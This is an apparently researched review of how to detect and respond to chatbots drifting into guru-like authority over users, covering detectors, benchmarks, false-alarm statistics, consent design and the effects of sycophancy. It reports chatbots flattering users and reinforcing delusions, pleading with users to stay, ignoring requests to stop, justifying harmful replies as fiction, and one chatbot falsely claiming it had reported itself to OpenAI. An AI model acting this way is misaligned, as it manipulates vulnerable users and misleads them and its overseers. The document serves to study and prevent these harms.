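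A guru-like persona can sound like a career coach, so a detector that looked for mystical words, or for distance from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis, could miss the last two exchanges.

Filling in the record takes judgement. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used a language model to label messages that endorsed a delusion, leaving out fiction, hypotheticals and jokes. A majority of three human raters agreed with 75% of the labels the model gave to chatbot messages, and the model found 82% of the chatbot messages that the majority had labelled. The raters agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for users' messages. Any automatic label for "fiction" or "fact" will reflect some of that disagreement.

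The chatbot's own assumptions about the user could also help detect a change of frame. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) had models state their assumptions about a simulated user during a conversation. Over 20 turns, all the models increasingly assumed that the user wanted emotional support and companionship. A program could compare these assumptions with what the user had asked for, though a shift may also mean that the model has correctly identified a lonely user.

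### Five votes from an AI chaperone

Rath, Armstrong and Gorman (2025), in *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships*, tested a simpler detector for parasocial relationships, which are one-sided attachments to a persona. After every message, their "chaperone", Claude Opus 4.1, judged five times whether the conversation so far showed such a relationship. The researchers tested three thresholds for blocking the conversation, requiring at least one, at least three or all five of the answers to be yes.

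They tested it on 30 dialogues that Claude had written, each with ten messages from the user and ten from the chatbot. Ten dialogues showed a parasocial relationship, ten showed a sycophantic chatbot without one, and ten showed neither.

| Votes needed | Parasocial dialogues blocked | Sycophantic dialogues blocked | Neutral dialogues blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
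| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Requiring all five votes separated the dialogues perfectly after an average of only 2.2 exchanges. Lower thresholds often misclassified flattery as attachment. That mistake would be tolerable if the response were to tone down the flattery, but not if it were to tell users they had grown too attached.

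Thirty dialogues establish very little. A detector that made no mistakes on 20 harmless dialogues could still have a substantial false-alarm rate. The highest rate p compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, solves this equation:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

The limit is about 14%. The same calculation for the ten parasocial dialogues gives a miss rate of up to 26%. These limits apply only to dialogues like the ones tested, which were crude. In one, the chatbot tells a user who feels lost, "I see your true self better than you do!" Real cases are often subtler, and a model may classify dialogues more accurately when a model from the same family wrote them.

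The chaperone also flagged one dialogue at the first message, in which the user called the chatbot the only source they trusted. A single message can't show that a conversation has changed, though this one may be worrying. Rath and colleagues describe their work as a feasibility study and call for tests in real use. They estimate that their method uses about ten times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot.

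Harmful conversations are rare, so even a large sample of real conversations may contain too few of them to measure how often a detector misses one. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen sessions with a mental health chatbot. Six contained suicidal or self-harm content, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. This suggests that fewer than 0.5% of all sessions contain a missed case, but with only six real cases, the system could still miss up to 39% of sessions with such content.

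### What detectors find in real companion chats

Nguyen and colleagues used conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They removed 41 transcripts containing only role play, leaving 114 from 110 people. Human coders labelled 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot judge whether one's feelings were justified. They separately labelled 35 kinds of harm, counting a harm only if the transcript linked it to the chatbot.

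At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations, or 63%, but in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Harm was visible in 12 conversations, so a perfect detector of these behaviours would have flagged at least 60 conversations with no visible harm. Some harm may have occurred outside the chats, but this is still a strong reason not to treat every sign of reliance as an emergency.

The researchers then tested three openly available models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, as detectors. They measured precision, the share of alarms that are right, and recall, the share of real cases that the detector finds. A score called F1 combines the two:

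F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Twelve of the 14 behaviours reached the researchers' standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70. The best detector scored 0.93 for deferring to the chatbot's emotional judgement and 0.70 for treating it as a genuine companion. No detector found any cases of the other two, having no need to talk to other people and returning compulsively, but the data contained only five examples of the first and one of the second. Both are central to dependence, but a transcript may be the wrong place to look for them, since a record of when someone opens the app would show compulsive returns more directly.

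These scores are probably better than a product would achieve. For each behaviour, Nguyen and colleagues report the best of many combinations of model and prompt, chosen using the same data. The detectors could also read up to five messages after the one they were judging, which a live detector can't do. The test sets contained one real case for every four other messages, but deference appeared in only 87 of 12,726 user messages, about 0.7%.

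That last difference would greatly lower the deference detector's precision. If its precision and recall were both 93% on the test set, the same error rates at the natural frequency would mean that only about 27% of its alarms were right. The true figure might be higher, because half of the other test messages were deliberately difficult, but it would still be far below 93%.

### Checking only the chatbot's replies

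In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft built a detector that checks the chatbot's replies, not the user's messages, for eight behaviours, including claims of consciousness, pleas for the user to stay, and claims to be better than human company. A small classifier screens each reply, and a large language model then checks the suspicious ones. The detector raises a flag only if both results are positive.

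On a human-labelled test set, the two-stage detector had a precision of 86% and a recall of 76%. On ordinary conversations from WildChat, a large public collection, the first stage cut the number of calls to the expensive model by 97%. The researchers also ran the detector on a small published set of chatbot replies from the conversations of people who had experienced delusions. A human reviewer accepted 97% of its flags, compared with 66% of those from the small classifier alone. That set contained many extreme replies, so precision would probably be lower in everyday use.

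In Martin's fourth exchange, the chatbot claims to see him more clearly than the people around him, which might count as presenting itself as superior to human company. But none of the eight behaviours clearly covers giving him permission to resign. The detector also wouldn't flag a conversation in which the user addressed the chatbot as "Master" if the reply was unremarkable. Checking only replies protects users' privacy, but much of the evidence of authority projection is in what users write.

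### Spiral-Bench and other multi-turn tests

Unlike a detector, which monitors live conversations, a benchmark tests a model before or after release. The best-known benchmark for this problem is Paech's *Spiral-Bench*, released in 2025. A language model, Kimi K2, plays a curious and suggestible "seeker" in 30 conversations of 20 turns each with the model under test. Another model then checks the transcripts for protective behaviours, such as pushing back or suggesting help, and risky ones, such as flattery, escalation and reinforcing delusions.

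The choice of simulated user affects how chatbots rank. *AI-induced psychosis* (2025) found that Claude 4 Sonnet did badly on Spiral-Bench but well with a different set of simulated users. Spiral-Bench's scoring is also debatable. In *AI Craziness Notes*, thezvi objects that it counts every claim of AI consciousness as risky, though whether AI can be conscious is an open question and the greater danger is a chatbot telling a user that they have awakened it. The four-part record would separate the two kinds of claim, because only the claim of being awakened by the user changes the chatbot's role.

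Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, checked whether such tests reflect how the products people use behave. Most researchers access a model through its API, an interface for programmers, rather than the app. Research assistants pasted the simulated seeker's messages into ChatGPT and compared the results with those from the API. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much risky behaviour through the API as in the app, and it suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

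Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 API results with Paech's from August. GPT-5 had shown about ten times as much risky behaviour as protective behaviour in August, but by October the ratio had reversed, though the model's name was the same. They had only 56 conversations, and their two human graders agreed only moderately. Still, the reversal is so large that a company would be unwise to rely on a test it ran before its latest update.

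Other benchmarks measure different parts of the problem. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues) identifies the turn at which a model gives in to a user's pressure, which is close to the record's fourth entry. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), simulated users grow more dependent in set phases, so researchers know when a detector should react. Most of these conversations are short. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses 12 turns, and *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) stops after six. Either is long enough to cover Martin's five exchanges, but not Brooks's three weeks.

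### Safeguards in long chats

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions. The researchers gave each model part of a transcript, usually up to 20 messages long, and had it write the next reply. They then moved on to the user's next real message, whatever the model had written. Newer models often did better, though not always. About 50% of GPT-4o's replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 16% of GPT-5.4's.

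Longer histories made several behaviours worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30% of the time, and this rose to 41% with 350 earlier messages added. Controlling for how often the earlier chatbot had behaved badly, the researchers estimated that each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about the same amount. The effects on flattery and on actively assisting harm were too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

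These figures come from replayed conversations, so no user could react to a better reply, and the tests left out the memory features that many products have. Still, they are a good reason not to rely on the chatbot to monitor itself, since its safeguards may be weakest in the conversations where they are most needed. A separate detector could have the same weakness if it is a language model that reads the whole history. Rath and colleagues tested theirs on only 20 messages. Updating a short record after each exchange would avoid rereading hundreds of messages, but an early mistake in the record could distort every later check.

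### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. Take a million conversations, of which 1 in 1,000 is truly harmful. Suppose the detector catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- true alarms: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- false alarms: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- share of alarms that are right: 900 / (900 + 9,990) ≈ 8%

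The assumed frequency is plausible. Sharma and colleagues rated about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs, and not all of those would have caused harm. The 1% false-alarm rate is optimistic because it covers the whole conversation. A detector that checked 20 messages, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each, would wrongly flag about 18% of harmless conversations.

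A second check with the same error rates would remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. It would confirm 810 of the 900 true alarms and only about 100 of the 9,990 false ones, so about 89% of the remaining alarms would be right. However, the two checks together would miss 190 harmful conversations, compared with 100 for the first alone.

Running the same model again is not an independent check. If it mistakes a vampire story for a real declaration of love, it will probably make the same mistake next time, because the text and the model's weights haven't changed. Suppose the first run raises 9,990 false alarms and 900 true ones, and a second run repeats 80% of the false alarms and 95% of the true ones. That leaves 7,992 false alarms and 855 true ones, so about 10% of the remaining alarms are correct.

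Rath and colleagues' results show this kind of repetition. In the sycophantic dialogues, 36 of the 100 user messages received at least one yes vote out of five. If every vote had been independent and equally likely to be wrong, about 0.5% of the messages would have received three or more yes votes, but 9% did. Some messages were easier to misread than others, and five votes from one model couldn't fully correct for that.

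Two different models are better, but they may still make the same mistakes. Akpinar and colleagues, for example, trained their small classifier largely on labels from the large model that later checks its flags. Several alarms in one conversation aren't independent either. In the delusion transcripts, a reply was about four to seven times as likely as usual to contain a given behaviour if the previous reply had contained it. Repeated alarms are therefore useful evidence that a behaviour has persisted, but they aren't separate confirmations. A more independent second check would use different information, such as when someone uses the app or how they answer a question.

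### What to do after an alarm

If 92% of alarms are false, the first response must do little damage when the alarm is wrong. The least intrusive response is a reminder that only the chatbot sees. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, tested when to send such reminders and what to put in them. Four language models played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Without reminders, the models gradually stopped showing the symptoms they were supposed to portray.

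The researchers sent some reminders on a fixed schedule and others only when a monitor detected drift.

| Reminder | Timing | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember your persona", in two sentences | Fixed | 22% |
| The same | When drift was detected | 27% |
| The full description of the persona | Fixed | 35% |
| The same | When drift was detected | 38% |
| A new instruction about the behaviour that had drifted | When drift was detected | 87% |

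Reminders triggered by the monitor had no clear advantage over reminders on a fixed schedule, and there were typically more of them, four or five per conversation instead of three. One explanation is that a monitor reacts only after drift has become large, while a schedule can act earlier. The content of the reminders mattered far more than their timing. Leins and colleagues conclude that monitoring is more useful for deciding what to correct than when to correct it. But they never tried the specific instruction on a fixed schedule, so they can't separate its effect from that of the timing.

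In Martin's case, a vague reminder would be to act as a helpful assistant. A specific one would be that the chatbot had made claims about his true self from one report of tiredness, and that the decision about his job was his. It is unknown whether this would work as well here. Leins and colleagues were trying to keep a model in an assigned persona, that of a student with ADHD, which is very different from a guru persona that the user wants to continue.

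Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *AI Psychosis*. They simulated users from the Reddit posts of people who often wrote about experiences such as paranoia or feeling unreal. A classifier scored each user message from 0 to 1 for delusion-related language. In conversations with GPT-5, the score rose by 0.021 per turn. When GPT-5 received the score, it became more cautious, and the score fell by 0.019 per turn.

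This is encouraging, but the same score guided the chatbot and measured the result, so some of the improvement could be a change of vocabulary. Two people also read 100 of the conversations and judged whether delusion-related language had decreased in each. Their answers matched whether the chatbot had received the score in 88% of cases. But the users were simulated, and they couldn't get annoyed and switch to another chatbot.

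Asking the user is more intrusive, but it can reveal things the transcript doesn't show. The user may say that they are writing a novel, or that they had agreed to follow orders for two weeks. The question should come from outside the persona, because Lawrence could have worded it to encourage Brooks to continue. What to ask and what counts as agreement are questions of consent.

Starting a fresh session removes the history that seems to weaken safeguards, but it also removes useful context, and a user attached to the character may feel it as a loss. It may also fail, because a memory feature or the user can bring the old frame back. One person in the harmful logs did this with a ritual message.

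Human review can consider more context than the other responses, but it is the most expensive and intrusive. In the example above, reviewers would have to read 10,890 conversations for every million. At five minutes each, that would take about 900 hours, most of it spent reading the private conversations of people who were fine. Even five minutes would be too short for a history like Brooks's. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more serious responses should require stronger evidence, and that automatic detection alone should never justify a drastic one. With so many false alarms, one alarm could justify a reminder or perhaps a question, but not a report to someone's family.

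### Fiction, prayer and privacy

False alarms would fall more heavily on users who role-play. Akpinar and colleagues used a large model as a judge on a set of Replika conversations, and it flagged 27% of replies for claiming a physical body. About three-quarters of the flagged replies contained actions between asterisks, the usual way to write stage directions in role play, compared with a quarter of the other replies. Akpinar's and Nguyen's teams both left role play out of the material they used to build or test their detectors, so their accuracy figures don't cover one of the main uses of companion apps.

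Exempting everything labelled as fiction would create the opposite problem. Moore and colleagues found that one model, Qwen 3.5, often justified harmful replies in its written reasoning by treating the conversation as role play or metaphor. In one case it wrote that it wasn't scientifically sentient, but that within the story the user's love had made it alive. The user may not have known they were in a story. A detector should therefore check for signs that both sides still treat the fiction as fiction, such as the user stepping out of it to discuss the plot.

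Religious practice is harder, because believers do mean their claims as fact. *The Dynamics of Delusion* counts as delusional any apparent belief that is physically impossible or "highly implausible relative to shared reality". Read literally, that could include a belief in miracles. Some models may already react to the subject itself. In the DelusionEval tests, models refused most often in conversations chosen for their metaphysical themes (18%, compared with 5% overall). Many of those refusals may have been right, because the conversations came from people with delusions, but a woman who asks which psalm to read after a funeral shouldn't be refused.

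The four-part record handles such cases better than a list of suspicious topics. A chatbot that explains what a psalm means in a user's tradition is reporting a claim she can check with her priest or rabbi, while one that says God has chosen it to guide her is claiming authority of its own. The line will sometimes be unclear, for instance when a user asks for a blessing, and people from that user's tradition would have to help draw it.

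Detection also requires a company to analyse very intimate conversations. Nguyen and colleagues warn that it could become a form of surveillance, especially if the company keeps the results as a profile or uses them to increase engagement. Using them for engagement is a serious danger because Williams and colleagues' simulated training produced chatbots that singled out the users who rewarded harmful replies, and a list of dependent users would make that easier. Akpinar and colleagues recommend encrypting the results, restricting who can see them, deleting them when they are no longer needed and never using them to judge individual users. A safeguard that acts during a conversation can hardly follow the rule against judging individuals, since even a gentle question depends on a judgement about that user. A company could reduce the risk by keeping the record only for the current conversation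 and barring its use in training or advertising, but the program would then miss a change that develops over several weeks of separate chats, as Martin's could.

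## Asking for consent before a chatbot takes on authority

A detector can identify that a chatbot has started giving orders, but not whether the user wanted them. In the invented conversation, Martin asked for daily instructions but never for a judgement of his true self. A chatbot could ask him what he wants, but his answer means little unless he is in a position to consent.

### Four conditions and three requests

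In medicine and research ethics, consent is usually valid only if the person has the relevant information, can understand and weigh it, is free to refuse, and can withdraw later. How strictly these conditions apply depends on the stakes. For example, a patient who is drowsy after an operation can choose lunch but probably can't give valid consent to a second operation.

The same is true of requests to a chatbot. A user might ask it to play a wise teacher in a story, to coach them daily, or to tell them what to do with their life.

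| Condition | Wise teacher in a story | Daily coach | What to do with my life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The teacher and his wisdom are invented | What the coaching covers, how long it lasts, and what the chatbot doesn't know | The chatbot has heard only the user's side and bears none of the consequences |
| Capacity | The user can tell the story from real life | The user can judge whether the plan is working | The user can weigh the advice, which is hard in grief, mania or exhaustion |
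| Freedom | The user can change the plot | Skipping a task brings no guilt or pleading | The chatbot keeps helping if the user rejects its advice |
| Withdrawal | The user ends the story | The user gets the ordinary assistant back | The user can stop asking, but may not be able to undo a resignation |

A sentence or two is enough to ask for consent to the story, and a short agreement could cover the coaching. The third request is much harder to satisfy, because withdrawing consent ends the advice but not its effects. A user can reasonably agree to hear the chatbot's opinion about their life, but that is a smaller commitment than letting it decide for them.

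Consent also can't make a chatbot's claims true. Martin can agree to take orders from the chatbot about his mornings, but his agreement doesn't give it any insight into his true self. Claiming to have that insight is overreach, even if he gladly accepts the claim.

A user's capacity to consent may change as they use a chatbot. Fudan University's report on AI companions argues that internet regulation has relied on the standard of a "reasonable person", and that companion apps systematically erode the rational decision-making that standard assumes. If so, consent given on the first day might be more meaningful than consent given in the third month. The controlled trials found only small increases in reliance and attachment, and they didn't measure capacity.

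### What Character.AI users reported

For *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, Bhat (2025) surveyed 344 users of Character.AI, where people talk to characters often based on fiction or celebrities. Bhat posted the questionnaire in January 2025 on two Reddit forums, one for general users and one for people trying to quit, then sorted the written answers into themes.

Bhat found signs of compulsive use in the answers of 77% of respondents. One had deleted the app three times and kept reinstalling it. Another felt guilty about leaving, as if they were abandoning someone. About 74% described what Bhat calls "boundary erosion and consent confusion", in which a conversation gradually became uncomfortable or coercive. One wrote, "I tried setting a boundary, but [the character] kept pushing." Another felt trapped and obliged to keep replying. Users who tried to delete their accounts saw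 a warning that they would lose "the love that we shared".

These percentages can't be applied to Character.AI users in general, because people chose whether to answer and a forum for people trying to quit will attract those who found quitting hard. Bhat collected no ages or other personal details, and sorted the answers without a second person to check them. Some themes also mix good and bad experiences. The 64% under "emotional scaffolding vs. emotional substitution" include people who used a character to practise opening up as well as people who had stopped talking to anyone else. Bhat calls the study exploratory. Still, the answers show how consent can fail in practice, since someone who says no to a character that then carries on has not been able to withdraw consent.

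As a remedy, Bhat proposes "dynamic consent scaffolding", which treats consent as continuing throughout the relationship. The app would ask users to opt in, invite them to renegotiate, and check how they were feeling. Characters would ask how fast the user wanted to go emotionally, point out differences in power, and regularly confirm that the user was in control. Bhat also wants users to be able to see who wrote a character, whether it has a memory, and which settings shape its emotional manner.

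Bhat makes this proposal in a few paragraphs, without building a prototype or reporting a test. The proposal also has the characters themselves ask for consent, which looks risky. A possessive boyfriend character that asks "are you comfortable with how close we're getting?" may deepen the intimacy that the question is meant to limit.

### The consent sequence

A consent-aware guardrail could instead put its questions in a separate message, outside the persona. The illustrative sequence below starts at Martin's third exchange, when he asks for daily instructions.

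1. Notice the new role. A program outside the chatbot records that Martin wants to hand over decisions about his mornings.
2. Name it. "You're asking the chatbot to decide how you spend your mornings. Until now it has only made suggestions."
3. Ask. "Would you like instructions, or a few options to choose from? If you skip this question, you'll keep getting suggestions."
4. Record the scope and expiry. "You'll get instructions for weekday mornings for two weeks. They won't cover your job, money, health or relationships. Type 'stop coaching' to end this at any time."
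5. Check again when the two weeks are up, or when a request goes beyond the scope. "You've asked for permission to resign, which is outside your agreement. The chatbot doesn't know your savings or your chances of finding other work. It can help you list what to check first."
6. Return to the default when he withdraws. "Coaching is off. Your schedule is still saved."

The last message contains no plea and no question, so Martin has no reason to answer it.

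The other two requests need different wording. For the story, one line is enough: "The teacher is fictional, and so is anything he says about your life." When asked what to do with one's life, the chatbot could reply, "I can tell you which option looks better from what you've told me, and why, but the decision is yours."

### Evidence for each step

The best evidence on consent concerns withdrawing it. The farewell experiment with Jessie showed that wording affects how easily people leave a chat. Ending a chatbot's role while continuing to talk to it may be harder, but the experiment didn't test that.

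When a user withdraws consent, the chatbot also has to actually give up its authority. Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* recommends opt-in consent that users can withdraw, though only for the use of personal data. It advises companies to test whether a chatbot has deleted a memory or only suppressed it temporarily, and warns that a chatbot may wrongly report that it has carried out a request. Allan Brooks's chatbot, for example, repeatedly claimed to have reported itself to OpenAI when it hadn't. Software outside the conversation should therefore switch the role off and confirm that it has done so.

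Some indirect evidence supports recording a precise scope. Leins and colleagues corrected persona drift far better with specific instructions than with vague reminders, so "weekday mornings only" may work better than "be careful". But nobody was asking their models to drop the limits. Kirk and colleagues' simulated users could largely override written instructions by asking, which is another reason to keep the record outside the chat.

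Software can detect some changes in a chatbot's role, although most alarms about rare harms would be false. Here, a false alarm would only lead the chatbot to ask the user an unnecessary question.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to name the chatbot's role. The study followed 18 American adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Most had started with practical tasks and moved to personal matters without noticing. One realised this only when wondering why a conversation with a chatbot was so upsetting. Whether a message would have changed anything for them is conjecture, as are the wording of the question, the two-week limit and the timing of later checks.

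Researchers could test the whole sequence in a trial by randomly giving the consent messages to half of the people who request coaching. They could then compare how often the chatbot made decisions outside the agreed scope in the two groups, and how users felt about those decisions two months later.

### Can someone consent from inside the story?

A user may already want to keep a guru-like persona by the time a detector finds it. The persona kept answering Brooks's doubts, so he would probably have agreed to continue if he had been asked in the second week.

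Accurate information about a chatbot may not be enough to free someone from dependence on it. One of Vecchione and colleagues' participants had a long romantic relationship with a persona he had created. He knew it was a program that catered to almost anything he wanted, but his heart still beat faster when he talked to it. Several of Bhat's respondents also knew that a character wasn't real but felt unable to leave it.

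Asking for consent early helps, since Martin is easier to consult at his third exchange than at his fifth. Asking outside the persona also helps. But a gradual change may offer no obvious early moment to ask, and a user who trusts the persona more than the company may dismiss a request made outside it as interference.

Frequent consent questions create a different problem, because people learn to click them away, as many do with cookie notices. Someone who sends 30 messages a day and gets a question after each one would see 900 in a month. There might be four or five if the questions came only at the start, when consent expired every two weeks, and when its scope changed. The guardrail could also replace the "OK" button with a choice between kinds of help and treat silence as a no, though some people would still pick whatever made the message disappear.

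### Limits agreed in advance

One partial answer is to let people set limits before they become absorbed in a chatbot. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. A user could decide in a calm moment that the chatbot must never tell them to leave a job or a partner, and that it should wind down the conversation after an hour. A tighter limit would take effect at once, but a looser one only after a day.

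Participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study already set their own session limits and wrote standing instructions telling the chatbot not to flatter them. But they had to keep enforcing these rules, which is hardest when someone is upset. Some chatbots also kept replying when participants tried to stop. When one participant ordered a chatbot to end the conversation and ask no more questions, it still replied that it wouldn't bother them. The researchers recommend that chatbots better support stopping points users choose and gradually slow long or repetitive conversations.

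Advance limits seem to conflict with the right to withdraw, since Odysseus couldn't change his mind, but the conflict is smaller if the limits bind only the chatbot. Martin can still resign or close the app whenever he likes, but he can't get this chatbot to order him to resign until the day's delay is over. However, a determined user can open another chatbot in seconds. An earlier decision also isn't always wiser, since someone may have set a limit out of embarrassment and later have good reasons to drop it.

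Limits may also need renewing when the model changes. The participant with the romantic persona said an OpenAI update had "lobotomized" the persona. A user who accepts one version as a daily coach hasn't necessarily agreed to a new version that behaves differently, and Vecchione and colleagues note that users usually can't refuse an update.

### When there is no one else to ask

Consent requires that the user could have said no. Several of Vecchione and colleagues' participants had lost access to therapy or couldn't afford it. One couldn't pay $200 or even a reduced rate, and another had nobody to talk things through with. Many knew about the risks of flattery, dependence and lost privacy but carried on because stopping would have meant losing the support they had. The researchers conclude that these users lack options more than information, and that their continued use isn't a sign of acceptance.

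The study is small, and people who volunteer to keep a diary for a month may be unusually reflective. The researchers also say they began with the view that existing AI governance is inadequate. But the argument doesn't depend on how common such users are, and it applies to anyone who would talk to no one if they didn't have the chatbot.

Consent can be valid even when someone has few options, as when a patient agrees to the only available treatment. The problem arises when a company makes the user's position worse by bundling things it could offer separately. A lonely man may need someone to listen at two in the morning without needing a prophet. If he would lose the listener by refusing the prophet, his agreement isn't free. A consent-aware guardrail should therefore let him refuse the chatbot's authority and keep its warmth. The guardrail can't supply a therapist, and the company shouldn't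 treat his agreement as permission to make its product harder to leave.

### Overreach and too little support

Some adults want to defer to someone else's judgment, and they may have good reasons. People join monasteries, hire strict trainers and ask a trusted aunt whom to marry. A chatbot that answered every request for this kind of direction by lecturing them about independence would also be failing them.

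In *LCAM* (short for Layered Cognitive Alignment Model), Reani and Tian (2026) offer a way to describe both kinds of failure. The model assesses whether a chatbot's behaviour fits the user's goals, the task and the ethical limits of the situation. It divides this fit into five layers. In each layer, a chatbot can do too little ("underfit") or too much ("overreach"). The examples below apply these layers to Martin.

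| Layer | Too little | Too much |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual: can he notice what matters? | The coaching limits are at the bottom of a long reply | Warnings interrupt him every few lines |
| Semantic: do they mean the same thing? | Nobody says what "coaching" includes | The chatbot assumes it includes his career |
| Affective: does the tone suit him? | It answers his exhaustion with a timetable | It says it sees him better than his friends do |
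| Cognitive: can he reason about the advice? | It leaves out the drawbacks of resigning | It makes the decision for him |
| Ethical: are its authority and limits clear? | It never says what it isn't qualified to judge | It refuses to discuss resigning at all |

Reani and Tian also count paternalistic refusal as overreach, because it can take too much control from the user. Consent messages that appear too often would be overreach as well.

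Reani and Tian apply the model to a published counselling dialogue in which a simulated client believed that her father might have wished she had never been born. The chatbot validated the belief, and she then stated it more strongly. That reply might have passed a test for warmth or politeness, but they find too much validation and implied professional authority in it, and too little effort to separate her feelings from the facts.

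LCAM is a vocabulary, not a measuring instrument. Reani and Tian haven't tested whether different people would classify the same conversation the same way, and they accept that reasonable people may disagree about how much support is right. LCAM also doesn't settle how much consent should count. If Martin wants a blunt answer about his job, an opinion with reasons may suit him better than an order or a refusal.

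### Rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT shouldn't answer a question about a major personal decision, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, but should help the user think it through. Under this rule, the chatbot in Martin's fifth exchange would not have given permission. The rule depends on the kind of decision, not on what the user has agreed to, so it protects people whose consent is doubtful but restricts adults who sincerely want a verdict.

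*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model, and the company calls it the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. Anthropic aims to keep its other guidance and its training consistent with the document. It admits that Claude's behaviour may fall short and promises to report such gaps openly, for example in the documents it publishes about its models. Conversation logs like those Sharma and colleagues studied are therefore a necessary check on any written rule.

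A comment on *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes an apparent instruction to Claude to be "especially careful" not to let users become attached to or dependent on it. The commenter objects that this could be bad for users who have no other relationships. Such an instruction emphasizes closeness, whereas OpenAI's rule concerns decisions. A chatbot could follow the instruction quoted in the comment by staying distant and still give users orders.

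Microsoft's rules for its own models are still a draft. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the 37-page document aims to keep humans in control of very powerful AI and will guide the company's models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. This kind of human control differs from a user's control over their own life, because a model that obeys every shutdown command could still tell Martin to resign.

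Microsoft's guidance for product designers, *Responsible AI*, is more relevant to Martin's problem. It tells designers to "support user judgment and reduce blind trust" and to let users steer and correct the system. In *Seemingly Conscious AI Is Coming*, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, fears that many people, including those with no existing risk of mental illness, will come to believe strongly that AI systems are conscious. A user who believes that may find it harder to withdraw consent, because switching off an AI coach would feel like hurting someone.

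## Whether disclosing uncertainty changes what users believe and do

Consent requires information, and a chatbot can provide some of it by disclosing what it is and how well founded its claims are. A company can easily add such disclosures without retraining its model. But a disclosure can be true and still be irrelevant to the decision a user is about to make.

### Four kinds of disclosure

In the invented conversation, Martin asked whether he might hand in his notice on Friday. The chatbot could have added any of these statements to its answer:

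| Disclosure | What it could change | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a machine." | Whether Martin thinks he is talking to a person | Whether the advice is good |
| "I may be wrong." | How much he trusts all of its answers | Which answers to doubt |
| "I'm unsure whether you should resign, because I don't know your savings or your chances of finding other work." | How much he trusts this answer, and what he checks first | Whether its other claims are sound |
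| "I tend to agree with you." | How much he reads into its agreement | Whether his plan is good |

Martin already knows that the chatbot is a machine, so telling him would add nothing. The warning "I may be wrong" casts as much doubt on his gym schedule, which was fine, as on the advice to resign. He can act only on the statement about savings, by checking his bank balance. The warning about agreement matters most to people who treat the chatbot's approval as evidence.

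### What an agreement is worth

Suppose a user gives an idea a 10% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each time the chatbot agrees, the user multiplies the odds by a factor k:

odds after n agreements = (1/9) × kⁿ

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds. If the user treats each agreement as doubling the odds, five agreements give 32/9, or about 78%. A disclosure that makes the user more sceptical lowers k:

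| Factor for each agreement | Belief after 5 agreements | Belief after 20 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | over 99.9% |
| 1.1 | 15% | 43% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

In a long chat, mild scepticism only delays a false belief. If each agreement from the chatbot strengthens the belief by a factor of only 1.1, the user seems well protected after five agreements, but their confidence still passes 78% at the 37th. Allan Brooks received more than 200 replies in a single conversation.

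The right factor is the ratio from Bayes' rule:

k = P(chatbot agrees if the idea is right) / P(chatbot agrees if the idea is wrong)

For a chatbot that always agrees, both probabilities are 1, so k is 1 and its agreement should not change the user's belief. If it agrees with 95% of good ideas and 80% of bad ones, k is about 1.2. Its rare objections are much stronger evidence, because it objects to 5% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones. One objection divides the odds that an idea is good by four, which lowers the user's estimate from 10% to under 3%. The formula treats each agreement as independent, but a chatbot that repeats its opinion of the same idea adds hardly any evidence, even if it is honest.

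People don't seem to correct by themselves for a chatbot's tendency to agree with them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants stated a guess, saw a new example from a GPT-5.1 chatbot, and guessed again. One version of the chatbot chose examples that fitted both the rule and the guess, such as 8, 10, 12 for someone who had guessed "increases by 2". Only 8.4% of its users found the rule, compared with 29.5% of people who saw random even numbers. Among people who used ordinary GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, and the group's confidence rose about as much as it did with the versions instructed to agree.

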